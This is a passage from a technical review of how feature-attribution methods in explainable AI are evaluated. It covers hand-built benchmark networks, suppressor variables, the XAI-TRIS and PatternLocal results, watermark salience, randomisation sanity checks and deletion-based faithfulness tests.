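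Gated weights are a version of the conditional rule. For example, a credit score might multiply salary by 1 for younger clients and by 3 for older ones. An older client with a salary of 1 unit then scores 3. The standard in XAI-Units always gives the gate (here, age) 0 points, so salary receives all 3. Shapley values give salary 2 points and age 1, because being older triples the weight on salary. The test counts this as an error, although the Shapley values show that age matters.

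Integrated Gradients matched the standard exactly here, but only because of how the hand-built network handles gate values between 0 and 1, which never occur in the data. If the network had computed the rule's multilinear form, Integrated Gradients would have given the same attributions as Shapley values and failed in the same way.

Lee and colleagues illustrate cancelling features with a medical example. A normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. The correct scores are the temperature's full effect for the temperature and an equal and opposite amount for the drug. In the hand-built network, the cancellation switches off the neuron involved, so its gradient is zero and all three gradient-based methods in the table give both features 0. Shapley values give each feature half the correct amount, since the temperature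 has no effect if the drug is added first. Halving the error cuts the squared error to about a quarter, close to the measured drop from 0.175 to 0.055.

The test of meaningful zeros is meant to check whether a method gives credit to a zero that carries information, such as a heart rate of 0. But the paper defines the correct score as the change in output when the feature is set to its baseline, which is also 0, so the correct score for such a zero is 0. The perfect marks in the table therefore don't show that any method can recognize a meaningful zero.

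Hand-built networks proved most useful for finding a software error. In one test, some inputs add the same amount to the raw score of every class, so they can't affect the final probabilities and should get no credit. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on the hand-built network but only 0.002 on the trained ones, too small for anyone to have noticed a problem. DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended a normalizing step for explanations of the raw scores, but the Captum library applied it to the probabilities instead. When Lee and colleagues explained the raw scores with the step restored, the error fell to zero.

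XAI-Units also contains image tests, which use trained rather than hand-built networks. The task is to recognize a shape or a dinosaur on a textured background. When the background gave no clue to the answer, about 95% of the attribution fell on the object for a convolutional network and about 70% for a vision transformer. When certain objects often appeared on certain backgrounds, the convolutional network's share fell to about half, as it should if the network had begun to use the background. The transformer's 70% is harder to interpret because the model classified only 82% of the test images correctly and may actually have relied partly on the background.

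### Why Integrated Gradients passes one test and fails the other

Integrated Gradients was exact on the hand-built AND network, but Schwenke and Atzmueller found no method that was reliable on any group of ANDOR datasets, including those with only AND gates.

The tests use different standards of correctness, and the one in XAI-Units suits Integrated Gradients well. A network can compute AND with only a sum and a threshold, as in $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. Such a network is symmetric in its inputs, so Integrated Gradients must divide the credit equally among those that differ from the baseline. XAI-Units also tailors the baseline to each case, which requires already knowing that the rule is a plain AND or OR.

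But the same hand-built network would also pass ANDOR's test. An extra input with no connection to the output has a gradient of zero everywhere, so it could never outrank a needed one. The choice of standard therefore can't be the whole explanation for AND, and training must matter too.

Training pushes a network's output to the right side of a threshold, but it doesn't force the weights on irrelevant inputs to zero. Such an input can shift the output from 0.97 to 0.99 without ever changing the answer. It can have larger effects between the allowed values of −1 and 1, where Integrated Gradients computes gradients but there are no training examples. Schwenke and Atzmueller also suspect that small variations of this kind caused many of the failures. If so, some of the "wrong" scores accurately describe the network's numerical output, though they still mislead anyone who wants to know which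 inputs decide the answer.

Some of the trained networks in XAI-Units may never have learned AND, so the rise in Integrated Gradients' error on AND from 0.000 to 0.044 is not a clear test of this explanation. Ten random inputs are all true only once in 1,024 cases, and a network that always answered "false" would have a prediction error of about 0.004. The trained networks averaged 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.003 over five training runs. ANDOR gives better evidence on trained networks, since its training data contained equal numbers of true and false outputs and its main results cover only networks that got every held-out case right. Applying ANDOR's measure to a hand-built version of the same formulas would separate the two causes, but neither paper does this.

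### Counting coloured pixels

The networks in AttributionLab are closer in size to real image classifiers. The main one has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, all set by hand. It takes an image with patches of several colours on a plain background and outputs the colour that covers the most pixels. For each target colour, it checks each pixel's red, green and blue values separately and responds only if all three match, which is an AND rule. It then counts the matching pixels. Every pixel in a coloured patch is therefore equally relevant.

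Zhang and colleagues scored each map on how much of its attribution fell on relevant pixels and how fully it covered those pixels. Integrated Gradients failed with the usual black baseline but passed with the images' true background colour, a very dark grey. The improvement is partly automatic, because a pixel that equals its baseline always gets an attribution of 0. An ordinary photograph has no known background colour to use as the baseline.

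LIME failed with one program for dividing the image into regions and passed comfortably with a newer one. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong, giving positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. Grad-CAM passed for pixels that supported the answer.

A second version of the network had extra channels that responded unpredictably to any unfamiliar colour, to imitate how trained networks behave on strange inputs. Zhang and colleagues used it to examine a common test of attribution methods, which adds pixels to a blank image in order of their scores and measures how the output rises. The correlation between the test's ranking of the methods and the correct ranking was 0.42 without the extra channels and 0.02 with them.

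AttributionLab provides less evidence about combinations of features, because its only AND operates within single pixels and its count adds the pixels up. The failures it reports therefore concern baselines, regions and signs, and they arise even when the pixels hardly interact.

### The right score for "true OR true"

The benchmarks in this section differ most in how they treat redundant inputs. In "true OR true", changing either input alone leaves the output true. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue that both inputs are important, and they criticize the definition of relevance that Tritscher and colleagues used because, as they read it, neither input would be decisive. Schwenke and Atzmueller criticize Tritscher and colleagues for the opposite reason, because their paper, as they read it, marks every redundant input as relevant when marking one would be enough.

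Here is what the different standards require when both inputs are true:

| Standard | True OR true | True AND true |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive when changed alone | Neither input | Both inputs |
| Smallest sufficient set (ANDOR) | Either input | Both inputs |
| Equal share of the change (XAI-Units) | Half each | Half each |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |

Each answer is right for a different purpose. Someone who wants to know what would happen if one input changed should see two zeros. Someone looking for the shortest justification of the output needs only one of the inputs, and someone dividing a reward should split it equally. *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions* (Harder, Jantsch and colleagues, 2023) sets out general conditions that a measure of importance should meet. It bases them on several existing measures, including responsibility,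 and connects them to Shapley values. Such conditions narrow the choice but don't determine one correct number.

The standards are not equally good, though, for finding out which kind of reasoning a model uses. A correct score for "true OR true" should at least differ from the correct score for "true AND true", but giving each input an equal share of the change produces the same score for both. The score for "true OR true" should also differ from the score for a model that always outputs "true". Giving both inputs zero fails this second test, because inputs to a constant model are never decisive and so also score zero. Of the numerical scores in the table, only the degree of responsibility passes both tests, as long as nobody rescales it.

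With more inputs, responsibility can also fail to distinguish between different rules. Suppose A, B, C and D are all true, and compare the rule "(A or B) and (C or D)" with the rule "at least three of A, B, C and D". Under both rules, A scores 1/2 because one other input must become false before changing A affects the result, and the same holds for B, C and D. For A, that other input must be B under the first rule but can be B, C or D under the second, and the scores don't show this difference.

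## Images in which irrelevant pixels help the model

In noisy data, an input that doesn't predict the label by itself can still help a model remove noise from another input. Such an input is called a suppressor variable. Benchmarks built from logical formulas treat an input that doesn't predict the label as one that a good model would ignore. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the example of a disease that changes the level of some marker in the body. If the normal level differs between men and women, a model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes and sex alone therefore doesn't predict it.

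Researchers disagree about what score a suppressor should get. The model does use the patient's sex, but a doctor who sees it highlighted may wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease.

### Two features, one of them pure noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features. The label $z$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $\eta$ is noise unrelated to it:

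$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The second feature alone predicts the label no better than chance, and the first alone predicts it imperfectly. A linear model that uses both outputs

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = w_1 z + (w_1 + w_2)\,\eta$$

This equals the label exactly when $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, so the best weights are (1, −1). The pure-noise feature gets a weight of the same magnitude as the informative one.

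It can also get a larger one. Suppose the noise in the two features is normally distributed and only partly correlated, with correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The best estimate of the noise in $x_1$ is then $c\,(s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, and the best model subtracts it:

$$f(x) \propto x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2$$

When the correlation is 0.8 and the informative feature's noise has three times the spread of the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature.

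A linear model's gradient is its vector of weights, which LIME approximately recovers. Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. (Wilming and colleagues' printed formula for it mistakenly includes squares, but this doesn't affect their conclusion.) If $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives 4 to the first feature and −3 to the suppressor. SHAP gives the same scores if it fills in absent features independently of the features that are present.

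The other version of SHAP, which averages over the values likely to accompany the known features, also gives the suppressor a positive score. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the expected output is 0.42 given only $x_1 = 4$, and adding the suppressor $x_2$ raises it by 0.58 to 1. Given only $x_2$, the expected output stays at 0. The suppressor's score is the average of its contributions in these two orders, 0.58 and 0, which is 0.29. The first feature scores 0.71.

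A few methods give the suppressor exactly 0. The simplest is Pattern, which Stefan Haufe and others proposed in 2014. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output across the data. The output here is $z$, which is unrelated to $\eta$, so the covariance is 0. Pattern can do this because it uses the training data as well as the model.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

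In 2021, Wilming and colleagues had found that most methods fail to separate suppressors from informative pixels in images that a linear classifier can sort. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to non-linear rules. Their pictures are 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from the game Tetris. There are four versions:

| Version | What determines the class |
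|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same two shapes in the same places, but each rescales the background instead of adding to it |
| Translated and rotated | A T or an L anywhere in the picture, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | Both shapes in fixed places, each positive or negative; the class depends on whether their signs match |

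Each version has three backgrounds: uncorrelated noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape contains much of the same noise as a pixel inside it. A model can subtract the outside pixel from the inside one to make the shape clearer, so the outside pixel is a suppressor.

Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on every version, and a logistic regression on the linear one. They chose the strength of the shapes so that average accuracy was at least 80%. They then ran 16 attribution methods, mostly at default settings, and compared the resulting maps with four maps that don't depend on the model: the outputs of two edge detectors (the Sobel and Laplace filters), random values and the picture itself.

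The correct pixels are those of the shapes. In the linear and multiplicative versions, they also include the empty place where the other shape would have been, because its absence is equally informative. One measure is the share of attribution on the correct pixels. Another is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the attribution would have to be moved to form the correct map. Clark and colleagues also checked how many of the highest-scoring pixels were correct.

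No method was best throughout, and many were no better than the edge detectors or random maps. The results differed by type of rule:

- **Linear:** Scores were similar for all three kinds of model. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend Pattern to neural networks, did well.
- **Multiplicative:** Scores varied more than in the linear version, but most methods did better than when the shapes could move.
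- **Translated and rotated:** Maps of the convolutional network were much better than maps of the fully connected one, even where both classified nearly every picture correctly. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method.
- **XOR:** PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best, probably because they tend to draw both shapes, which is the right answer for every XOR picture. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter again beat most methods.

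The XOR results don't show whether anyone could recognize an XOR rule from the attribution scores, because a map that highlights both shapes counts as fully correct and would look the same under AND. The shapes' scores also don't have to cancel to zero, as they did for XOR in the hand calculation, because here a shape is positive or negative relative to a neutral baseline.

Smoothing the noise lowered the scores in most cases, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. The drop was clearest in the translated and rotated version, but the shapes there were also fainter, with a weight in the picture of 0.375 with smoothed noise compared with 0.575 with uncorrelated noise. Edge detectors did well because sharp shapes stand out against a smooth background, so a high score does not prove faithfulness here, just as it does not in the pointing game.

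### Correcting the false positives

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted Pattern to explain single outputs of non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model with weights $w$ around the input, as LIME does. It then applies this linear model to the training examples, giving more weight to those near the input, and measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output $\tilde y = w \cdot x$:

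$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ stabilizes the estimate when data are scarce, and $a_j$ is the feature's score.

They illustrate it with an XOR-like rule. Two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ determine the label, which is positive if they have the same sign. The model sees $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is noise. The best model computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1s_2$. Its gradient is

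$$(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$$

The signals have opposite signs in every negative example, so the suppressor $x_3$ has the largest gradient of the three. PatternLocal avoids this because the noise cancels in $\tilde y$, so $x_3$ has a covariance of 0 with $\tilde y$.

However, the proof uses covariances from the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the examples would be spread almost equally in all directions, so the formula would return weights proportional to the original ones. The correction therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the features vary together. In the simulation, the suppressor's average score was close to zero.

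On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR version and in the translated and rotated version, except when the latter had smoothed noise. In that case it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes did worse. Gjølbye and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of suppression by keeping the strength of the XOR shapes fixed while gradually replacing uncorrelated noise with smoothed noise. The other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable, which is good evidence that suppressors cause some of the false positives.

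These results probably overstate how well the method works. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned its four settings on a separate set of pictures so that its maps matched the correct ones as closely as possible. Several competing methods had no settings to tune. This tuning also wouldn't be possible when explaining a real model, because the correct maps aren't known.

The second benchmark consists of brain scans with artificial lesions. Each scan has three to five lesions, and a convolutional network must tell whether they are compact or irregular. PatternLocal and LIME scored segments of the scan instead of single pixels. Lower numbers are better in both measures:

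| Method | Earth mover's distance, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 only | Attribution off the lesions, all scores | Off the lesions, scores above 0.9 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| GradientSHAP | 0.102 | 0.158 | 90% | 55% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |

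With all scores included, PatternLocal did worse than the gradient-based methods and even the edge detector. With only scores above 0.9 included, it had the shortest distance, but a larger share of its attribution fell outside the lesions than with Integrated Gradients. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the cut-off more realistic because people look mainly at the brightest segments, and they note that the gradient-based results varied greatly between scans. Coarse segments also limit how closely any map can match a lesion. Still, the table doesn't support their conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods".

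### Watermarks that stand out

In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and others reported that LRP had exposed a classifier that recognized horses partly by a photographer's watermark. This became a standard example of attribution revealing what a model has learned. But a watermark is conspicuous, and LRP might have highlighted it even if the classifier hadn't used it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained convolutional networks on three versions of the data. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none of the photographs in the third.

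The networks trained with the informative watermark learned to rely on it. Clark and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat. These networks scored 0.92 on similar data but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced data scored about 0.89 on all three versions.

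Attribution barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image, using Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, two forms of LRP and DeConvNet. The ratio was about 1 for images without the watermark and about 2 for the same images with it, regardless of how the network was trained. When they compared networks trained on informative and balanced watermarks, the training data explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in the ratio, while the watermark's presence in the test image explained 61% to 70%. The ratio also rose with the watermark when it was computed from an edge detector's output or the raw pixel values, neither of which depends on training.

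They then stored the same images with dark pixels as high numbers and bright ones as low numbers. The networks classified equally well, but under GradientSHAP and one form of LRP, the watermarked area now got less attribution than the same area without a watermark. The same happened under Integrated Gradients for the networks trained with watermarks. A likely reason is the default baseline of zero, which keeps pixels stored as low numbers from scoring highly under these methods. DeConvNet and the other form of LRP still highlighted the watermark.

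A second experiment, on photographs of animals and vehicles, varied the brightness of whole images. For every method except DeConvNet, the share of attribution on the lightness channel followed the brightness of the test image, whether or not brightness had been informative in training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends mainly on how much a structure stands out. For these networks and default settings, they provide strong evidence that a bright watermark on a map doesn't show that the network uses it as a shortcut. Their evidence that the maps have little to do with the model is weaker. The watermark received the most attribution in networks trained without watermarks, but it did affect those networks, whose performance fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the data where most dogs had one. The ratio also uses absolute values, so positive and negative scores within the watermark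 add up even if their effects on the output cancel. Adding the signed scores might separate the networks better. Clark and colleagues also say that informativeness and novelty may contribute to attribution, and they tested only one convolutional architecture.

### Faithful to the model or to the data

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that a method should give a non-zero score only to features statistically associated with the label, which they call the statistical association property. They argue this because people assume that an important feature is related to the outcome. A radiologist checks whether the highlighted tissue is linked to cancer, and a biologist takes a highlighted gene as a lead. Highlighting a suppressor misleads both, even when the score describes the model accurately.

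On the opposing view, an attribution describes the model, which in the two-feature example computes $x_1 - x_2$. Raising $x_2$ by 1 while holding $x_1$ fixed lowers the output by 1, so a score of 0 for $x_2$ would be false. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that attributions should be "true to the model" for some purposes and "true to the data" for others.

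The dispute is partly about what it means to use a feature. Haufe and colleagues point out that the output in such an example is statistically independent of the suppressor. When the noise $\eta$ varies in the world, both features change together and the output stays the same, but the output does change if someone edits $x_2$ alone. Removing $x_2$ also lowers the model's accuracy, so faithfulness tests that remove features tend to give higher scores to methods that mark suppressors.

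The statistical association property considers one feature at a time, which is a serious problem for rules that combine features. Under XOR with two independent features that are each present half the time, neither feature alone is associated with the label, though together they determine it. A method with this property would have to give both a score of 0. The same problem arises for the gate in the conditional bat classifier. If the hitter, glove and bat are independent and each present half the time, the output is positive half the time whether or not there is a hitter.

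XAI-TRIS itself has this problem. Clark and colleagues state that the correct pixels in their XOR version meet the definition. But each shape is positive equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class.

Testing for association given the other features would count the XOR features as relevant again, but it would also count suppressors, since $x_2$ is informative once $x_1$ is known. The two can be impossible to tell apart from data. Suppose a label is 0 or 1 at random, and $x_1$ is the label flipped whenever a random bit $x_2$ is 1. Here $x_2$ is noise that the model needs in order to recover the label from $x_1$. But the data have the same distribution as when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are random bits and the label is their XOR. Only knowledge of how the data arose can distinguish the two cases, which supports Haufe and colleagues' broader claim that the model alone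 is not enough to interpret its scores.

"True to the data" also has more than one meaning. Chen and colleagues use it for the version of SHAP that averages over likely values, which spreads credit among correlated features. That version can give credit to a feature the model never receives. In their mortality model, body mass index got a score even though they had left it out of the inputs. The same version of SHAP gave the suppressor 0.29 in the two-feature example, so it doesn't meet Haufe and colleagues' standard either.

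In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the better version of SHAP depended on the purpose. With a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they chose the features with the version that ignores correlations. For gene discovery, they used real measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response caused by 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that averages over likely values found more of the 40.

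The uses of attribution therefore call for different standards:

| Use | What the scores must describe |
|---|---|
| Telling a loan applicant what would change the model's decision | The model |
| Finding inputs that a developer can drop without changing the output | The model |
| Finding genes or brain regions related to a disease | The data |
| Finding a shortcut, such as a watermark | Both: the model must rely on the feature, and the feature must be linked to the label in a way that may not last |
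| Choosing a treatment that changes the patient's outcome | Cause and effect, which neither standard establishes |

Auditing a model for discrimination also needs both standards. A high score for sex in a hiring model could mean that the model favours one sex, or that it corrects for a difference between the sexes that is unrelated to ability. In the disease example, deleting sex from the inputs would leave the marker's normal difference between men and women uncorrected, so the model's diagnoses would depend on sex more than before.

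## Randomisation and feature-removal checks

Nobody knows what rules most real models follow, so there are no correct scores to compare an attribution with. Researchers instead damage the model and see whether the attribution changes, or remove the features that the attribution ranks highest and see whether the output changes.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

Some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a model and so can't explain one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on the model by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and computing the maps again. If a method gives almost the same map for a network that has learned nothing, its maps can't help anyone debug the trained one.

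One test randomised the network layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until the whole network was random. Another randomised single layers and left the rest unchanged. The networks were Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. This network has only memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images, so its attribution maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

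The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation check. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was randomised. The result for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

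The bird stays visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values, which stay the same when the weights change. In a network with one convolutional layer, even a random filter gives a map that shows edges, for a different reason. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby neurons are active. The same neurons are active throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there and changes only where the picture does.

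### Objections to the randomisation tests

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, disputed an early version of these results in *A Note about*. They traced their method's apparent failure to the analysis, which discarded the signs of the scores and included pixels that equal the baseline. Those pixels score zero for every network. About 80% of a typical digit image is black, so with a black baseline most of the scores always match. Two sets of scores that are zero at the same 80% of pixels and otherwise random have a rank correlation of about 0.98.

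When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation dropped to zero. They agreed that visualisations needed more work, since people look at the picture rather than the numbers. So Integrated Gradients scores depend on the model's weights, but someone looking at an unsigned map may not notice.

Another objection is that the choice of task can make the maps for trained and random networks similar. In a digit image, the digit is the only object, so a correct map for the trained network highlights it. A random network may also respond to the digit because nothing else is there. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps are then no evidence against the method.

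They built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random network does. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. The maps highlighted the digit for a network trained to name digits and the shape for a network trained to identify shapes.

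This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. However, the evidence is mostly example maps, and it doesn't show that the method is reliable. Guided Backpropagation kept highlighting the dog's outline in Yang and Kim's scene networks, even when the dog carried little information. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that a well-designed randomisation test may be too easy to pass to distinguish between methods.

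In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that randomisation tests conflict with removal tests. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did worse than the gradient when the researchers randomised the weights, but much better when they blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and measured the fall in the output. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but their two explanations for the conflict don't depend on trusting them.

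First, the usual similarity measure, SSIM, favours noise because it depends on how two maps vary together, patch by patch. A method that output new random numbers every time would get a nearly ideal result. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so this bias may explain some of the gradient method's success.

The second is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't depend on it either, and a faithful map stays dark there. Strongly active channels also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of channels is ten times as active as another of equal size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive contribution. By their theorem, the weaker group then has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

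Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In one such network, ResNet-34, randomising a late layer left the outputs strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should barely change. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but that researchers should not use the amount of change to rank methods.

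Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and it randomises from the bottom layer up. This made the gradient-based methods look worse, as one would expect if noise had helped them. The other version randomises the whole network and compares the complexity of the two maps, without measuring their similarity:

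$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map for the random network. A random network should give a less informative map, so a larger rise in entropy counts as better. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient on this measure, reversing the original result.

Hedström and colleagues also measured the tests' reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. In all 16 settings, at least one of the new versions scored higher than the original, though often only slightly, and the best score was 0.74. In a few cases, a real method ranked below random scores. The outputs of all the attribution methods they tested changed to some degree when the weights became random, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no test.

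### What a pass establishes

Passing a randomisation check shows that the scores depend on the model, but not that they describe it correctly. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to test explanations, likewise notes that a changed explanation doesn't guarantee that the original one was right. For example, a gradient map flipped left to right depends on the weights exactly as much as the original does, so it passes whenever the original passes, even though it highlights the wrong side of the photograph.

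A method can also pass the randomisation check without recovering the rule a network uses. Suppose one network computes AND and another computes OR on whether a photograph contains a hitter and a glove. For a photograph with both, Shapley values can give (1/2, 1/2) for either network. Randomising either network will almost certainly change its scores, say to (0.1, −0.3), so Shapley values pass for both networks without showing which computes AND and which computes OR. The gradient and Grad-CAM also pass, but Kim and colleagues found that both did badly on complex rules.

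### Removing features

Removal tests compare the attribution scores with how the model responds when features are removed. For a deletion curve, a researcher removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each step. A steep fall counts in favour of the attribution. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and restores features in the same order, so a steep rise counts in favour of the attribution. Researchers usually summarise each curve by the area under it.

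Jay DeYoung and others proposed two simpler measures for text in 2020. Let $R$ be the selected features, $x_{\setminus R}$ the input without them, $x_R$ the input with nothing else, and $s$ the model's score for the answer it originally gave. Shanklin and colleagues write the measures as

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

A high comprehensiveness score means the answer depended on the selected features. A low sufficiency score means those features were enough by themselves, so lower is better despite the name.

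We can calculate these for the photograph with a hitter and a glove, where removing a feature sets it to 0. The table compares an explanation that selects only the glove with one that selects both features. Under XOR, the model's answer is "negative", so $s$ is its score for that answer.

| Rule | Glove only: comprehensiveness | Glove only: sufficiency | Both: comprehensiveness | Both: sufficiency |
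|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under OR, removing either object alone doesn't change the output, so someone who tests one feature at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though the output depends on at least one being present. Under AND, keeping only the glove eliminates the output.

The explanation "glove" therefore gets the best comprehensiveness score and the worst sufficiency score under AND, and the reverse under OR, although it omits the hitter in both cases. Under XOR, even the complete explanation gets the worst comprehensiveness score, because a photograph is negative whether it has both features or neither.

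Conditional rules are worse. Take the conditional bat classifier and a photograph with a hitter, a glove and a bat:

| Selected features | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Hitter and glove | 0 | 0 |
| Glove and bat | 1 | 0 |
| Glove | 1 | 1 |

The hitter is the gate, and the glove is the branch in use. If both are removed, the model switches to the bat and still outputs 1, so comprehensiveness is 0. The glove and the bat score perfectly on both measures because together they guarantee the output, but they leave out the gate. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline also rank these two features highest, so an attribution that gives the gate a score of 0 scores perfectly on both measures.

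Deletion and insertion curves have complementary blind spots. Suppose the photograph also contains a bench, which the model ignores, and compare three rankings. The figures are the average output over the four points of each curve:

| Ranking | AND, deletion | AND, insertion | OR, deletion | OR, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitter, glove, bench | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Hitter, bench, glove | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
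| Bench, hitter, glove | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first ranking is correct. Under AND, deletion gives both rankings the same score, because the output is already 0 once the hitter is removed. Under OR, insertion gives them the same score, because the hitter alone is enough. Anyone who doesn't know the rule should therefore use both curves. Comparing deletion scores across models would also be a mistake, since the correct ranking gets 0.25 for one rule and 0.50 for the other.

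### Unnatural inputs

Removing a feature from the input to a logical rule just means setting it to 0, but removing part of a photograph or scan leaves a gap that something has to fill. The model's output may then fall only because the filled image looks strange, whichever features are missing.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the filling matters. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant) and tested seven saliency methods on 116 scans. They filled the deleted patches with an extreme dark value, an extreme bright value or the scan's own minimum. As a fourth option, they blocked the patches inside the transformer's attention calculation, so that the model never processed them. These are the areas under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is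 better:

| Method | Extreme dark | Scan's minimum | Extreme bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. With the extreme dark filling, every method scores within about 0.01 of a random ranking, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all of them clearly beat the random ranking. Poolpol and colleagues think the extreme values created such strange images that the choice of patches hardly mattered.

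They also conclude that the ranking of methods depends on what fills the removed regions. The table supports this only weakly for the two best methods, because their order changes but their confidence intervals overlap heavily. The stronger finding is that any difference from random disappears. Attention masking avoids filling in patches, but a scan with missing parts still differs from the complete scans the model learned from.

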